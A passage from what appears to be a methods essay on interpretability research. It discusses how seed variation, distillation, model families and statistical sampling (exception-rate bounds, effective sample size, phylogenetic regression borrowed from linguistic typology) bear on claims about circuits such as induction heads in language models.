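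Trajectories correlated at 0.99 on average between two seeds of the same model size, and at 0.95 between two models of different sizes. A single curve fitted to all 36 models, with the training step as its only input, explained 95 per cent of the variance. The agreement is strong, but it probably makes the timing look more exact than it is. Any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints are at or before step 1,000, but by then each comes at about twice the step of the one before, so seeds whose heads formed at steps 550 and 950 would look the same.

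Larger models had a higher peak score, but this may be because they have more heads. Pythia-410M has 384 heads and Pythia-160M has 144, and the highest of 384 scores will tend to exceed the highest of 144 even if size makes no other difference. The scores also describe only the heads' attention patterns, not their function.

Models trained with the same recipe but different seeds can agree in detail. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer, 3-million-parameter transformer with no MLP blocks, using four different seeds. They measured how strongly each head promoted or suppressed particular next tokens, then drew a map that put tokens with similar patterns close together. Induction examples, numbers, word endings and other kinds of token occupied much the same regions for all four seeds.

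Models trained from different seeds can also use different attention heads for the same task. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model from six seeds on children's stories, some of which contained a secret code that the model had to recall later. All six models learned to retrieve the code. In one, four heads in the first layer were responsible. Ablating them cut accuracy from 84 to 15 per cent, while ablating all 32 heads in the last two layers left it at 83. In the other five, the heads that Xu's method picked out were in the last three of the eight layers.

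Xu also ablated four heads in a second seed, choosing those with the same numbers as the first seed's four. Accuracy fell from 53 to 25 per cent, and Xu concludes that the two seeds share these heads. That seems doubtful, because head numbers are arbitrary in separately trained models. The random heads ablated as a control in the second seed also came from the last two layers, so removing any four first-layer heads might have done similar damage.

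### When seeds disagree about the rule

In both of these studies, the seeds at least appeared to follow the same rule. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, built a task in which different seeds can follow different rules. Each document is a list of statements that assign values, followed by a question. In ordinary words, it might say "Mia lives in Oslo" three times, mixed in with facts about other people, then "Mia lives in Rome" once, and then ask where Mia lives. The right answer is always the latest value, in this case Rome. But the old value always appears several times and the new one only once, so "choose the latest" and "choose the rarest" give the same answer on every training document.

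To separate the rules, Liao and Liang edited test documents so that the counts changed places. The first "Oslo" stays and the other two become "Rome", so Oslo now appears once and Rome three times. Rome is still the latest value, but Oslo is the rarest. They then measured

Δ = [log p(Oslo) − log p(Rome)] after the edit − [log p(Oslo) − log p(Rome)] before it

If the bracket is −7 before the edit and −5 after it, Δ is +2. Repeating "Rome" has lowered the model's confidence in Rome, as a preference for rare values would. A negative Δ means that repetition raised the model's confidence. A model that used only recency would have a Δ near zero. The main measure is the share of 400 test documents with a positive Δ. A share near 1 indicates a preference for rare values, a share near 0 a preference for repeated ones, and 0.5 no consistent preference.

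Liao and Liang varied how often the old value appeared and how far the last update was from the question, with five settings of each, and trained three seeds of a 26-million-parameter transformer in each of the 25 conditions. All 75 models answered at least 99.9 per cent of ordinary questions correctly. But the measure differed by more than 0.3 between seeds in 13 conditions, and in eight it was above 0.5 for some seeds and below for others. In the most extreme condition, the three seeds scored 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977. The standard error from the choice of test documents was only about 0.025, so a researcher who had only the first model would have reported a clear result, and one who had only the last would have reported the opposite.

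Formation time was much more consistent. The three seeds' average formation times, judged from a sudden fall in the training loss, were between 4,220 and 6,100 steps with three copies of the old value, between 1,740 and 2,660 with five, and between 740 and 1,180 with eight. Liao and Liang conclude that the training text determines when a mechanism appears but not which one, as long as the two rules never conflict in that text.

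Doubling the length of the learning-rate schedule, with the same seed and data, also changed the measure, by up to 0.55. Models with 4 or 12 layers instead of 8 differed from the originals about as much as models trained with different seeds did. In one run, the measure rose from 0.34 at step 10,000 to 0.86 at step 12,000, long after the circuit had formed, while accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. Comparing two models at one checkpoint each can therefore make a temporary difference look lasting.

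The measure records how a model's output changes when the text is edited, so it doesn't identify the heads involved. The language is also artificial, but the condition that makes the seeds differ may be common in ordinary text, where the latest statement of a fact is often also the least repeated. Previous-token heads are useful for predicting almost any text, which may be why they appear consistently across seeds. Before relying on one seed, a team should ask whether a different rule would have given the same training loss.

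### Changing size, architecture or data

A circuit found in a small model can be a cruder version of the one in a larger model, so a claim based on the small model alone may describe the larger one badly. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for attention heads that help Pythia models work out what an ambiguous word means, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the 14-million-parameter model, one head in layer 3 directed an average of 76 per cent of the noun's attention to the word that settled its meaning. That word always came just before the noun, so a head that simply attends to the previous token would also have scored well. When Rivière and Trott inserted words such as "kind of" between the two, or used a verb as the clue, the small model's heads were fragile, while several heads in the 410-million-parameter model still attended to the clue.

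Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) provide the cleanest comparison of architectures in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They trained six seeds each of a Pythia transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model on the same text in the same order. Mamba and RWKV carry a running summary of the text forward instead of attending to earlier positions. From step 80 onwards, the models' word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more, even between architectures.

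This agreement in behaviour is little evidence that the models share circuits. Mamba and RWKV have no ordinary attention heads, so they can't contain the induction circuit as defined here. Michaelov and colleagues also found that word frequency, the frequency of short phrases and similarity in meaning to the context explained up to 98 per cent of the variance in the models' predictions. Models with different circuits could agree closely just by learning these regularities.

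Xu studied a 124-million-parameter model that its developer had trained first on one collection of English web pages and then on another. The same five induction heads passed the test at the end of each phase, so the circuit survived a modest change of text. Finding out whether different text would produce a different circuit requires training a separate model from scratch on each collection.

### A triple for detecting distillation

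Distillation is harder to study because a student model may resemble its teacher for reasons other than distillation. Linguists have the same difficulty with borrowing, and some now sample languages in threes. They examine a focus language for borrowed features and compare it with a neighbour, which is an unrelated language in contact with it, and a benchmark, which is a relative of the focus language that has had no contact with either of the other two. For example, Mawng and Kunbarlang, two unrelated languages of northern Australia, both have special pronouns for exactly two people. Mawng's close relative Iwaidja has none, so contact is a plausible source for the pronouns in Mawng.

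The design can be adapted to networks, with a distilled student as the focus, its teacher as the neighbour, and a close relative of the student that didn't learn from that teacher as the benchmark. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B could be the student and DeepSeek-R1 the teacher. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for just as long on the same problems, but with solutions written by people, would be a better benchmark than the original Llama-3.1-8B, because a difference between the student and the original might be due to further training of any kind.

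Suppose that a mechanism comes in two variants, A and B:

| Student | Teacher | Benchmark | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B | The student acquired A by learning from the teacher |
| B | A | B | The student inherited B, and distillation left it alone |
| A | A | A | Inheritance, contact and independent convergence all fit |
| A | B | B | Distillation changed the mechanism without copying the teacher's, or the extraction runs were noisy |

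A shared absence is weaker evidence of influence than a shared presence. If a student model and its teacher both lack a circuit, the student may have lost it because further training damaged it, regardless of the teacher. Similarly, Maltese has almost lost the endings that mark two of something, which Gulf Arabic keeps and neighbouring Sicilian lacks. This may not reflect Sicilian influence, because languages often lose such endings without contact.

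In the first two rows, the student does not count as another independent model, because its variant came from its teacher or its ancestor. To test whether learning from a teacher can *produce* a circuit, a team would need students with their own random initial weights, and comparison models trained from those same initial weights on ordinary text. It should also train several of each, since Liao and Liang's results show how much two runs can differ by chance.

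### Suites that allow these contrasts

Several developers have released suites of models that differ in planned ways, or have saved enough checkpoints to compare stages of training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses several of these suites to compare the order in which models acquire skills. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) covers other suites that include post-trained versions.

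| Suite | Contrasts it allows | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, with the extra seeds | Ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters; single runs up to 12 billion | One English dataset; each seed changes both weights and data order |
| Parc (Michaelov and colleagues) | Three architectures, six seeds each, same text in the same order | 130 to 169 million parameters; short runs |
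| OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 | Sizes of 1, 7 and 13 billion; two generations at 7 billion | The generations may differ in several ways at once |
| Amber and Crystal, from LLM360 | Mostly natural language or a mixture with more code, both at 7 billion | One model of each kind |
| BLOOM and BLOOMZ | Base and instruction-tuned versions at five sizes up to 7.1 billion | Some BLOOM checkpoints appear to be duplicates |
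| SmolLM3-3B | Checkpoints from three documented stages of training | One size |

Released checkpoints can be mislabelled, so they need checking before use. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* examined 40 BLOOM checkpoints and found that ten of them formed five byte-for-byte identical pairs, even though the two checkpoints in each pair were labelled as different training steps. The study could not determine which label was correct, so it excluded both checkpoints in each pair.

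Checkpoints may also be too far apart. After the first thousand steps, Pythia has one every thousand steps, or about every 2 billion tokens. Only one therefore falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, when Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. Seeds also need to be checked for outliers. van der Wal and colleagues found that two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs had sudden jumps in training loss and unusually low final accuracy.

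### When nobody has released the seeds

A fair objection is that most developers release only one set of final weights per model, so researchers can't make these contrasts for the models people care about most. Trott replies that a question can be important even if it is hard to investigate, and that few studies need all of these contrasts. For example, a study needs checkpoints to compare when circuits form, but not to compare where they are.

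When models trained with other seeds aren't available, a researcher has to claim less. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that the information available about a model determines which inferences it can support, and that researchers often don't examine this. With one released model, a researcher can show that a training recipe sometimes produces a circuit, but not that it usually does.

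Smaller models can partly fill the gap by showing that a mechanism varies across seeds, but they may miss variation that appears only in larger models. Van der Wal and colleagues tracked how well simple classifiers could read linguistic information from Pythia's activations during training, and the trajectories at different model sizes correlated at 0.94 to 0.99. But the outlier runs occurred only at the largest of the five sizes, and Rivière and Trott found heads at 410 million parameters that were more robust than any they found at 14 million.

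Developers could also release short replicates, which are models trained from a new seed but stopped early. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, that is 8.4 × 10^22 operations, or about 233,000 GPU hours at 10^14 operations per second per GPU. At an assumed $2 an hour, one extra seed would cost about $470,000. But in three models with about a billion active parameters, Xu found that the induction and previous-token circuits had formed within the first 2.1 per cent of training. Training a new seed on only 5 billion tokens would take about 580 GPU hours and cost less than $1,200. It would show whether the circuit forms, but not whether it changes later.

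### A small factorial design

A factorial design trains a model for every combination of the factors under study. To separate the parallel design from the shared web text, a team could use four factors:

- **Block design:** attention and MLP blocks work side by side or in turn.
- **Data:** text from Common Crawl, or books and encyclopedia articles from which the team has removed anything that also appears in the web text.
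- **Size:** 70 or 160 million parameters.
- **Seed:** the same four seeds in every combination.

This makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 runs. As in the Parc models, runs with the same data and seed should train on the same sequences in the same order. The two block designs have weight matrices of the same shapes, so runs that differ only in block design can also start from identical weights. The team should measure how often tokens repeat in each dataset, and how reliably a repeated token is followed by the same token as before, because Aoyama and colleagues showed that these two quantities affect whether induction heads form. Without these measurements, the team could mistake an effect of repetition for an effect of web text.

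Michaelov and colleagues trained for 4,000 steps of 512 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, or 2.1 billion tokens. That is probably long enough, since induction heads emerged after about 840 steps on average in Xu's 124-million-parameter model, but a pilot run should confirm this. The training costs below use the same assumptions as before.

| Size | Runs | GPU hours per run | Total GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
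| 70 million | 16 | 2.4 | 39 |
| 160 million | 16 | 5.6 | 90 |

The total is about 130 GPU hours, or $260. Finding the circuits could easily take more GPU time than training the models. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed ten GPU hours per extraction on average. At that rate, three extractions for each of the 32 models would take 960 hours, although models this small should need less. It makes sense to apply the coding sheet to every model, since measuring attention and ablating a few heads takes little compute, and to fully extract circuits from only a handful.

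Suppose the team finds the unusual form of the circuit in these numbers of models, out of eight in each cell:

| Block design | Web text | Books and articles |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 7 | 6 |
| In turn | 1 | 2 |

Changing the block design changes the number of models with the unusual form by six in eight with web text and four in eight with the other data, an average of 62.5 percentage points. Changing the data changes that number by one in each row, in opposite directions, so its average effect is zero. In this invented case, the parallel design is the likely cause, at least at these sizes. If every cell had four models with the unusual form and four without, neither factor would explain the split. The team should then check whether the split follows size or seed, and whether the two forms of the circuit reach the same training loss.

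## How many independent models a claim needs

In the factorial design, eight models combine the side-by-side layout with web text. Finding the unusual circuit in all eight would limit how common exceptions can be, but it wouldn't show that every model of this kind develops the circuit. If 30 per cent of such models lacked it, a team that trained eight would still find it in all of them about 6 per cent of the time.

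### A limit on the exception rate

Let e be the exception rate, the share of the population that lacks the mechanism. A model drawn at random has the mechanism with probability 1 − e, so n independent draws all have it with probability (1 − e)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of e at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − e)^n = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent models, all with the mechanism | Upper limit on the exception rate |
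|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | just under 10% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

If all n sampled models show the mechanism, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is approximately 3/n, and the approximation is good for 20 models or more. In a hypothetical example, the claim that the Pythia-160M recipe "reliably" produces induction heads rests on nine seeds out of nine. The exact bound for nine seeds is 28 per cent, so as many as 28 per cent of seeds could still fail.

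One exception weakens a claim without ruining it. If 11 of 12 models have the mechanism, the upper limit on the share of models that lack it rises from 22 to 34 per cent. To bring that limit down to 5 per cent, a team needs 93 models with one exception, instead of 59 with none. The team shouldn't reduce the requirement to 59 by adding a condition that happens to exclude the exception, for the reason Dryer gave about tone and relative clauses.

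The formula assumes that the team drew its models at random from the population named in the claim and that the coders recognise every exception. If they recognise only 80 per cent of the models that lack the circuit, the limit for 12 models rises to 0.22/0.8, or about 28 per cent. When the population is small, the formula gives too high a limit. If the population is 30 unrelated models and all 12 tested have the circuit, the same 5 per cent standard allows at most 5 exceptions among the 30, or 17 per cent.

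### Adjusting for relatives

Independence is usually the hardest of these conditions to meet. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for people sampled in clusters, such as pupils from the same class, and it can be applied to models. Suppose that n models come in families of m, and let r be the correlation between two models in the same family. If r is 0, relatives are no more alike than strangers, and if r is 1, they always match. When each result has variance s², the average of all n has variance

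(s²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

because each model varies together with its m − 1 relatives. The average of N independent results would have variance s²/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

N = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For 20 models in four families of five, with r = 0.8, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, so the 20 models count as about 4.8 independent models. If all 20 have the mechanism, using 4.8 instead of 20 in the first formula raises the limit on the exception rate from 14 to about 47 per cent.

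| Correlation within families | Effective sample size | Upper limit on the exception rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 11.1 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 47% |
| 1 | 4 | 53% |

Eight unrelated models are better evidence than these 20 if r is above about 0.38. Adding more models from the same families soon stops helping. With a thousand models in each of the four families and r = 0.8, the sample would still be equivalent to fewer than five independent models.

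Combining the two formulas is an approximation, because the first gives the chance of a perfect record and the second comes from the variance of an average, so the same N need not work for both. The approximation is exact at r = 0. It is also exact at r = 1, because each family is then a single case and four independent families all have the mechanism with probability (1 − e)^4. Between these values, the exact answer depends on how relatives come to match. Suppose that a whole family copies its ancestor with probability 0.8, and that otherwise each member independently develops the mechanism or doesn't. The correlation is then 0.8 and the exact limit is 42 per cent, so the approximation is cautious in this case.

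A team also can't estimate r from a perfect record, because the results don't vary. When it analyses the results, it can estimate r from other traits of the same families. If it can't do that, it can report the limit for r = 1, which means counting families rather than models.

Real families also differ in size. In the sampling frame of 25 models from eight families, Llama has eight members and OPT has one. If r is 0.8 in every family, the plain percentage of the 25 that have a mechanism is only about as precise as a percentage from 6 independent models, because so many of the 25 are Llama or Mistral models. The balanced sample, with one model per family, is equivalent to 8 independent models. Giving each model in a large family less weight makes the full 25 equivalent to 8.9, so testing the other 17 models would add the equivalent of less than one independent model.

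None of this corrects for what all the families share. In *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help*, Macklin-Cordes and Round (2022) recount Dryer's worry that the whole world may in effect be one linguistic area, in which some patterns reflect very remote history. Current language models share a much more recent history, since most are transformers and many learned from the same archive of the web. The safest response is to include those shared features in the claim, as in "transformers trained on web text". Macklin-Cordes and Round also note that a sample strict enough to remove every known dependence may be too small for statistics.

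### Six areas that lean the same way

Dryer's solution was to require independence only between continent-sized areas. If there is no real preference, each of the six areas is equally likely to lean either way, and the chance that all six lean the same way is 1 in 32 (3.1 per cent), the figure Dryer gives.

Five areas would all agree by chance 1 time in 16, or 6.3 per cent of the time, so six is the smallest number that can meet the usual 5 per cent standard, and all six have to agree. Five are enough only if the researcher predicted the direction beforehand. *The Greenbergian Word Order Correlations* uses this one-directional calculation, which gives 1 in 32 for five areas and 1 in 64 for six. An earlier version of the test had five areas, and according to Macklin-Cordes and Round, Dryer treated agreement in four of them as a "trend". That seems generous, because at least four of five tossed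 coins will match 37.5 per cent of the time.

The test ignores the size of the majority in each area. Among languages with the verb before the object, prepositions were more common than postpositions in all six areas, but in South America only by five genera to four. One more South American language with postpositions, from a genus not already in the postposition count, would have produced a tie there, and the result would no longer have been significant.

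The test also misses many real preferences. If each area had a 90 per cent chance of showing the preference, all six would show it only 53 per cent of the time. In *Significant and Non-significant Implicational Universals*, Dryer therefore tentatively accepts five areas out of six if the preference in those five is strong and the sixth goes only slightly the other way. The tendency of verb-initial languages to put the possessor after the noun passes because the only area that disagrees does so by two genera to one. A proposed preference about the order of numerals and nouns fails because Africa goes against it by 31 genera to 6.

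For networks, the test suits a choice between two variants of a mechanism, such as the clock and the pizza. Each "area" would be a group of models that, as far as anyone can tell, shares no weights, recipe, teacher or training text with the other groups. If OPT, Pythia and Falcon count as one group, the balanced sample of eight models contains six groups, which is just enough to pass. The test is less suitable for deciding whether a circuit is present, because it models chance as a coin toss, and a network with random weights should pass the coding sheet far less than half the time, if it passes at all.

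Even a unanimous result across groups shows only a preference, because a variant found in 60 per cent of the models in every group would pass the test even though 40 per cent of the models lack it.

Conditional claims need comparison cases as well. In Dryer's database, only one language out of 421 is an exception to the rule that languages with plural prefixes put the subject before the object. But languages with plural suffixes put the subject first just as often (95 per cent of the time, on average across the areas), so the prefixes make no difference. Similarly, the rule that a transformer with an induction head has a previous-token head in an earlier layer is little evidence of a link between the two if nearly all transformers without induction heads have previous-token heads too. To test the link, a team needs models with and without induction heads in each of its six groups.

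### How many languages would justify an absolute universal

A claim that allows no exceptions needs far more cases. In *Quantitative Standards for Absolute Linguistic Universals*, Piantadosi and Gibson apply two statistical methods, one frequentist and one Bayesian. A frequentist method limits how often a researcher will wrongly declare something impossible. To estimate that error rate, they used the frequencies of 138 features in WALS:

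1. They treated the recorded frequencies of a feature's types as the true ones.
2. They drew languages independently from those frequencies.
3. They checked how often a type that does exist failed to appear in the sample, since a researcher who had only that sample might call the type impossible.
4. They averaged the error rate over the features and repeated the process for different sample sizes.

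Dryer's counts show why such errors are common. Object-first order appeared in 4 genera and other orders in 250. A sample of 50 genera drawn independently from those frequencies would miss object-first order 45 per cent of the time, and a sample would need 189 genera to bring that risk below 5 per cent.

Across the 138 features, Piantadosi and Gibson needed between about 250 and nearly 1,500 languages for an average error rate of 5 per cent, depending on how they estimated the true frequencies. Their rule of thumb comes from the fact that even the most optimistic estimate fell below 1 per cent only after 500 languages, as they explain in a page of the paper that Bickel reproduces. The languages have to be independent only with respect to the feature being studied, but Piantadosi and Gibson still doubted that anyone could find 500. Counting by geography would give far fewer, though more independent,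 cases.

A Bayesian method compares the hypothesis that exceptions are impossible with the hypothesis that they occur at some unknown rate, by how well each predicts the data. The result depends on which rates seemed likely beforehand. For example, with 59 independent models and no exceptions, the data favour the claim that exceptions are impossible by 60 to 1 if every rate from 0 to 100 per cent seemed equally likely, but by only about 3 to 1 if the range was 0 to 5 per cent. Rare exceptions are usually the realistic alternative, so 59 models without an exception are only weak evidence that there are none.

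Piantadosi and Gibson conclude from both methods that the number of independent languages required is generally out of reach. Other linguists have drawn on this result. Culbertson, Schouwstra and Kirby (2020) point out that word order within noun phrases has been carefully analysed in only about 700 languages, so any one missing order could be absent by chance. Blevins (2012), in *Duality of patterning*, observes that more absolute universals have turned into statistical tendencies as linguists have described more languages.

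Interpretability researchers can sample 500 models for some claims. At 2.4 GPU hours per run, training 500 seeds of a 70-million-parameter model would take 1,200 GPU hours and cost about $2,400. *On the geometry and topology of representations* trained 703 much smaller networks of each design. Many seeds of one recipe can support a strong claim about that recipe, but they count as only one case for a claim about recipes in general. There also aren't 500 independent developers to sample.

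Piantadosi and Gibson also asked that each claimed universal come with a measure of the strength of its evidence. *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses* is an attempt to do this for languages. For circuits, the upper limit on the exception rate would be a suitable measure, and it can be reported in one line.

### Support that does not come from counting

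Counting can't establish an absolute universal, and Bickel rejects two other ways that linguists have tried to argue for one. The first is to explain away counterexamples. In Gokana, a language of Nigeria, linguists can state the permitted sound patterns for whole words without mentioning syllables. A linguist who believes that all languages have syllables can still assume that Gokana has them and add special restrictions to make the analysis fit. But linguists could defend almost any universal this way, and Bickel asks why they shouldn't accept that some languages lack syllables.

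The other argument, associated with Chomsky, is that a universal is justified if we need it to explain how anyone can learn a language. Bickel replies that learners can pick up such patterns from what they hear without assuming syllables. An argument that a structure must exist fails if something else could explain the same facts.

For networks, a mathematical proof can answer this objection by ruling out every alternative within a defined class. The theorems on one-layer transformers and attention sinks do this for particular tasks. Such a proof establishes that a mechanism is necessary, but to apply it to trained models, a researcher still has to show that they satisfy its assumptions and perform the task it covers.

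A causal account of training could also support an absolute claim, though less firmly. It must identify what in the data or objective rewards the mechanism and explain why training doesn't settle on a rival mechanism. It should also predict when the mechanism will be missing. Aoyama and colleagues provide much of this for induction heads by identifying the amount and reliability of repetition at which the heads form. If an account can't rule out the rival, different seeds may develop different preferences, as they did in Liao and Liang's experiment.

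A good way to test a causal account is to train models close to the boundary it predicts, where it could easily be wrong. One such model may be more informative than another ten ordinary ones. But an account tested only in small models could still fail in larger ones, so an absolute claim based on it should be limited to the tested conditions. A causal account is useful even if exceptions turn up. Dryer notes that linguists want to know why object-first languages are rare, even though such languages exist.

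### When to stop adding to a variety sample

The limit on the exception rate tells a team how many models it needs when it wants to know how common exceptions are. The size of a variety sample is harder to fix in advance, because nobody knows how many variants there are to find. Miestamo writes that increasing the size of such a sample has a positive effect on variety, and Ploeger and colleagues write that more languages are often better. Neither statement tells a researcher when to stop. The following rule is a proposal:

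1. Choose each new model from a family, and if possible an architecture, that the sample doesn't yet include.
2. Use the coding sheet to decide whether its mechanism is a new variant.
3. Pause when five models in a row have added nothing new.
4. Draw 12 further unrelated models at random from the population as a check set. If none of them shows a new variant, stop. Otherwise, add the new variant and go back to step 1.

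If the first check set contains nothing new, the same formula shows that the undiscovered variants together make up at most 22 per cent of the population. The run of five in step 3 can't be used to calculate such a limit, because the team chose those models for being different and kept going until it got such a run. Repeating step 4 causes a similar problem, so the team should report how many check sets it used.

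In 1953, I. J. Good published a formula, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating from a random sample the chance that the next case will be of a new type. The chance is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of cases in the sample. If 13 of 20 models have variant A, 5 have B, one has C and one has D, the chance that the next model will have a new variant is about 2/20, or 10 per cent.

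A team that uses released models may well run out of unrelated families before it completes a check set. It should then report that it has covered every known family in the frame. If it wants more variety, it will have to train unusual models itself.

### Minimum samples by scope

The table applies these results to the ladder of scopes. The first row uses the earlier procedure for sampling within a model, and the numbers in the other rows follow from the formulas. No published standard for circuits requires the numbers in the table. "Usually" and "most" mean more than half, and "nearly always" and "nearly all" mean more than 95 per cent.

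| Claim | Smallest sample | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint uses the mechanism | About 12 tasks with three templates each, and repeated runs on two or three tasks | A claim about that checkpoint and class of tasks |
| A recipe usually produces it | 5 seeds with no exception, or 8 with one | Fewer than half of all seeds lack it |
| A recipe nearly always produces it | 59 seeds with no exception, or 93 with one | Fewer than 5% of seeds lack it |
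| A model family usually has it | 5 seeds with no exception at every size covered | Fewer than half of seeds lack it at any of those sizes |
| Open transformers favour variant A over B | 6 independent groups that all lean towards A | A preference, possibly with many exceptions |
| Most open transformers have it | 5 unrelated models with no exception, or 8 with one | Fewer than half lack it |
| At least nine in ten open transformers have it | 29 unrelated models with no exception | Fewer than 10% lack it |
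| Open transformers with X are more likely to have Y | 6 independent groups, each with models that have X and models that lack it | A link, if Y is more common alongside X in all six |
| Nearly all transformers in a stated range of recipes have it | 59 models with no exception, each trained on a recipe drawn at random from the range | Fewer than 5% of that range lack it |
| All transformers, or all networks, have it | No number is enough | Requires a proof, or a tested causal account for a narrower claim |

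When the models are related, the minimum applies to the effective sample size. Five families of four models with r = 0.8 count as 20/3.4, or 5.9, independent models, which is enough for "most" but far short of the 29 needed for "nine in ten". A team that can't reach the number for its claim should choose weaker wording. In the invented survey that found induction heads in 18 of 20 unrelated models, the upper limit on the exception rate is 28 per cent, which supports "most open transformers" but not "nearly all".

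## Correcting for ancestry in the analysis

Twenty models from four families may carry only as much information as five independent ones, but a team that has analysed all 20 can keep them by including their ancestry in the regression. The regression then allows for similarity between related models and gives each of them less weight as evidence. Typologists have developed several ways to do this. Applying them to circuits is only a proposal so far.

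### From family averages to random intercepts

The simplest correction is to average the models in each family and analyse the averages. This stops large families from dominating, but it discards the differences within families. It also treats an average of eight Llama models as no more reliable than a single measurement from OPT.

A random intercept for each family avoids both problems. Suppose a team wants to know whether models trained on more code rely more on their induction heads. Let x be the percentage of code in a model's training text, and y the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the team ablates the heads. For model i in family j, the regression is

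y_ij = a + b × x_ij + u_j + e_ij

Here a is the overall level, b is the slope and e_ij is noise specific to one model. The random intercept u_j raises or lowers every member of family j by the same amount. The regression treats the u_j as draws from a bell-shaped distribution whose variance, t², is estimated from the data. If the noise has variance s², the correlation between two members of a family is t²/(t² + s²), which is the r in the formula for effective sample size.

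This assumption also makes the regression pull estimates for small families more strongly toward the overall level. For a family with n members, the estimated difference from that level is the observed difference multiplied by n × t²/(n × t² + s²). If t² and s² are equal, the multiplier is one-half for a lone model and eight-ninths for a family of eight. When the outcome is whether a circuit is present or absent, the same terms go into a logistic regression.

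### An invented example with 12 models

These are invented data for 12 models from three families.

| Family | Code in the training text (%) | Drop in accuracy after ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 7, 9, 11, 13 | 32, 28, 28, 32 |
| Q | 17, 19, 21, 23 | 39, 43, 37, 41 |
| R | 27, 29, 31, 33 | 51, 47, 53, 49 |

Across all 12 models, the correlation between code and reliance on induction heads is 0.93. If the models were independent, a correlation this strong would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

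Within each family, however, the correlation is exactly zero. The whole pattern comes from P being low on both measures and R being high on both. The families presumably also differ in depth, tokenizer and length of training, any of which could be responsible. Three families would also fall in the same order on two unrelated measures one time in six by chance.

A plain random-intercept regression would miss this. It uses a single slope for differences within families and differences between them, and here the three family averages lie on a straight line. When fitted by maximum likelihood, the regression attributes that line to code and leaves the family intercepts nothing to explain, so it still reports a slope of 0.93. The team has to give the two kinds of difference separate slopes:

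y_ij = a + b_within × (x_ij − the family's average x) + b_between × (the family's average x) + u_j + e_ij

Now b_between is 1 and b_within is 0, but the 95 per cent interval for b_within is wide, from about −0.8 to 0.8, because the share of code in the training data differs by at most 6 percentage points within a family. Code may therefore still have an effect, but the apparent evidence for it came from differences between only three families. To test for an effect, the team could train several models by the same recipe, varying the share of code from 0 to 40 per cent.

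Jäger found the same pattern in real data when testing Hay and Bauer's claim that languages with more speakers have more distinct sounds. The correlation across 1,182 languages was 0.39. When Jäger estimated it separately at each level, it was 0.58 between families and −0.07 between languages within a family. Jäger concludes that a third factor, probably linked to geography and history, explains the correlation, and that a direct causal link is essentially ruled out. The second conclusion may be slightly too strong, because an effect that takes many thousands of years to develop could appear between families but not within them.

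### Regression on a tree

Random intercepts treat all members of a family as equally close. Jäger points out that they make Spanish as similar to Greek as it is to Portuguese. They also treat the Mongolic languages, which split up 700 to 800 years ago, the same way as the Afro-Asiatic languages, which split up more than 10,000 years ago. If networks were grouped by developer, two fine-tuned copies of the same base model would count as no closer than two models the developer trained separately.

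A family tree can supply a different expected correlation for every pair. Take four invented models. A and B are fine-tuned copies of one base, C is a separate model from the same developer, and D comes from a developer with no known links to the first. Put the root of the tree at 0 and the finished models at 1. Under the simplest assumption, that a trait changes at random along the branches, two models' expected correlation is the point at which their branches split. If A and B split at 0.8, C left their line at 0.3 and D shares nothing with them, the covariance matrix V is

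| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Inclusive sampling and bias control in language typology* (Guzmán Naranjo and Becker, 2021) shows part of a similar matrix for languages. The entry for German and Dutch is 0.83, and the entry for German and Spanish is 0.67. Fulniô, a Brazilian language with no known relatives, has an entry of 0 with all three.

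The regression is then y = Xb + e, where X holds the predictors and the errors e have covariance s²V. The estimate of b is

b = (XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹ XᵀV⁻¹y

Multiplying by V⁻¹, the inverse of V, reduces the weight of models with close relatives in the sample. When the team wants only an average, for example, A and B each get 17 per cent of the weight, C gets 28 and D gets 38. If ablation lowers the four models' accuracy by 50, 54, 40 and 20 points, the plain average is 41 points and the weighted average is 36. Together the four count as about 2.6 independent models.

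A random intercept per family is the special case in which every pair within a family has the same entry and every other pair has an entry of 0. The matrix can also describe relationships that a tree cannot, such as a model with two parents. If a team merged B and D in equal parts, it could set the merged model's entry with each parent to 0.5, provided that the trait blends in proportion to the weights.

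Not every trait drifts freely. Jäger assumes instead that a trait is like a "random walk on a leash", which wanders but gets pulled back towards a typical value. The covariance between two languages is then

(σ²/2λ) × e^(−λt)

where t is the length of the path between them on the tree, λ is the strength of the pull and σ sets the size of the random changes. With λ = 1, the correlation is 0.37 at a path length of 1 and 0.14 at 2. This version may suit circuits that continued training tends to restore because they are useful.

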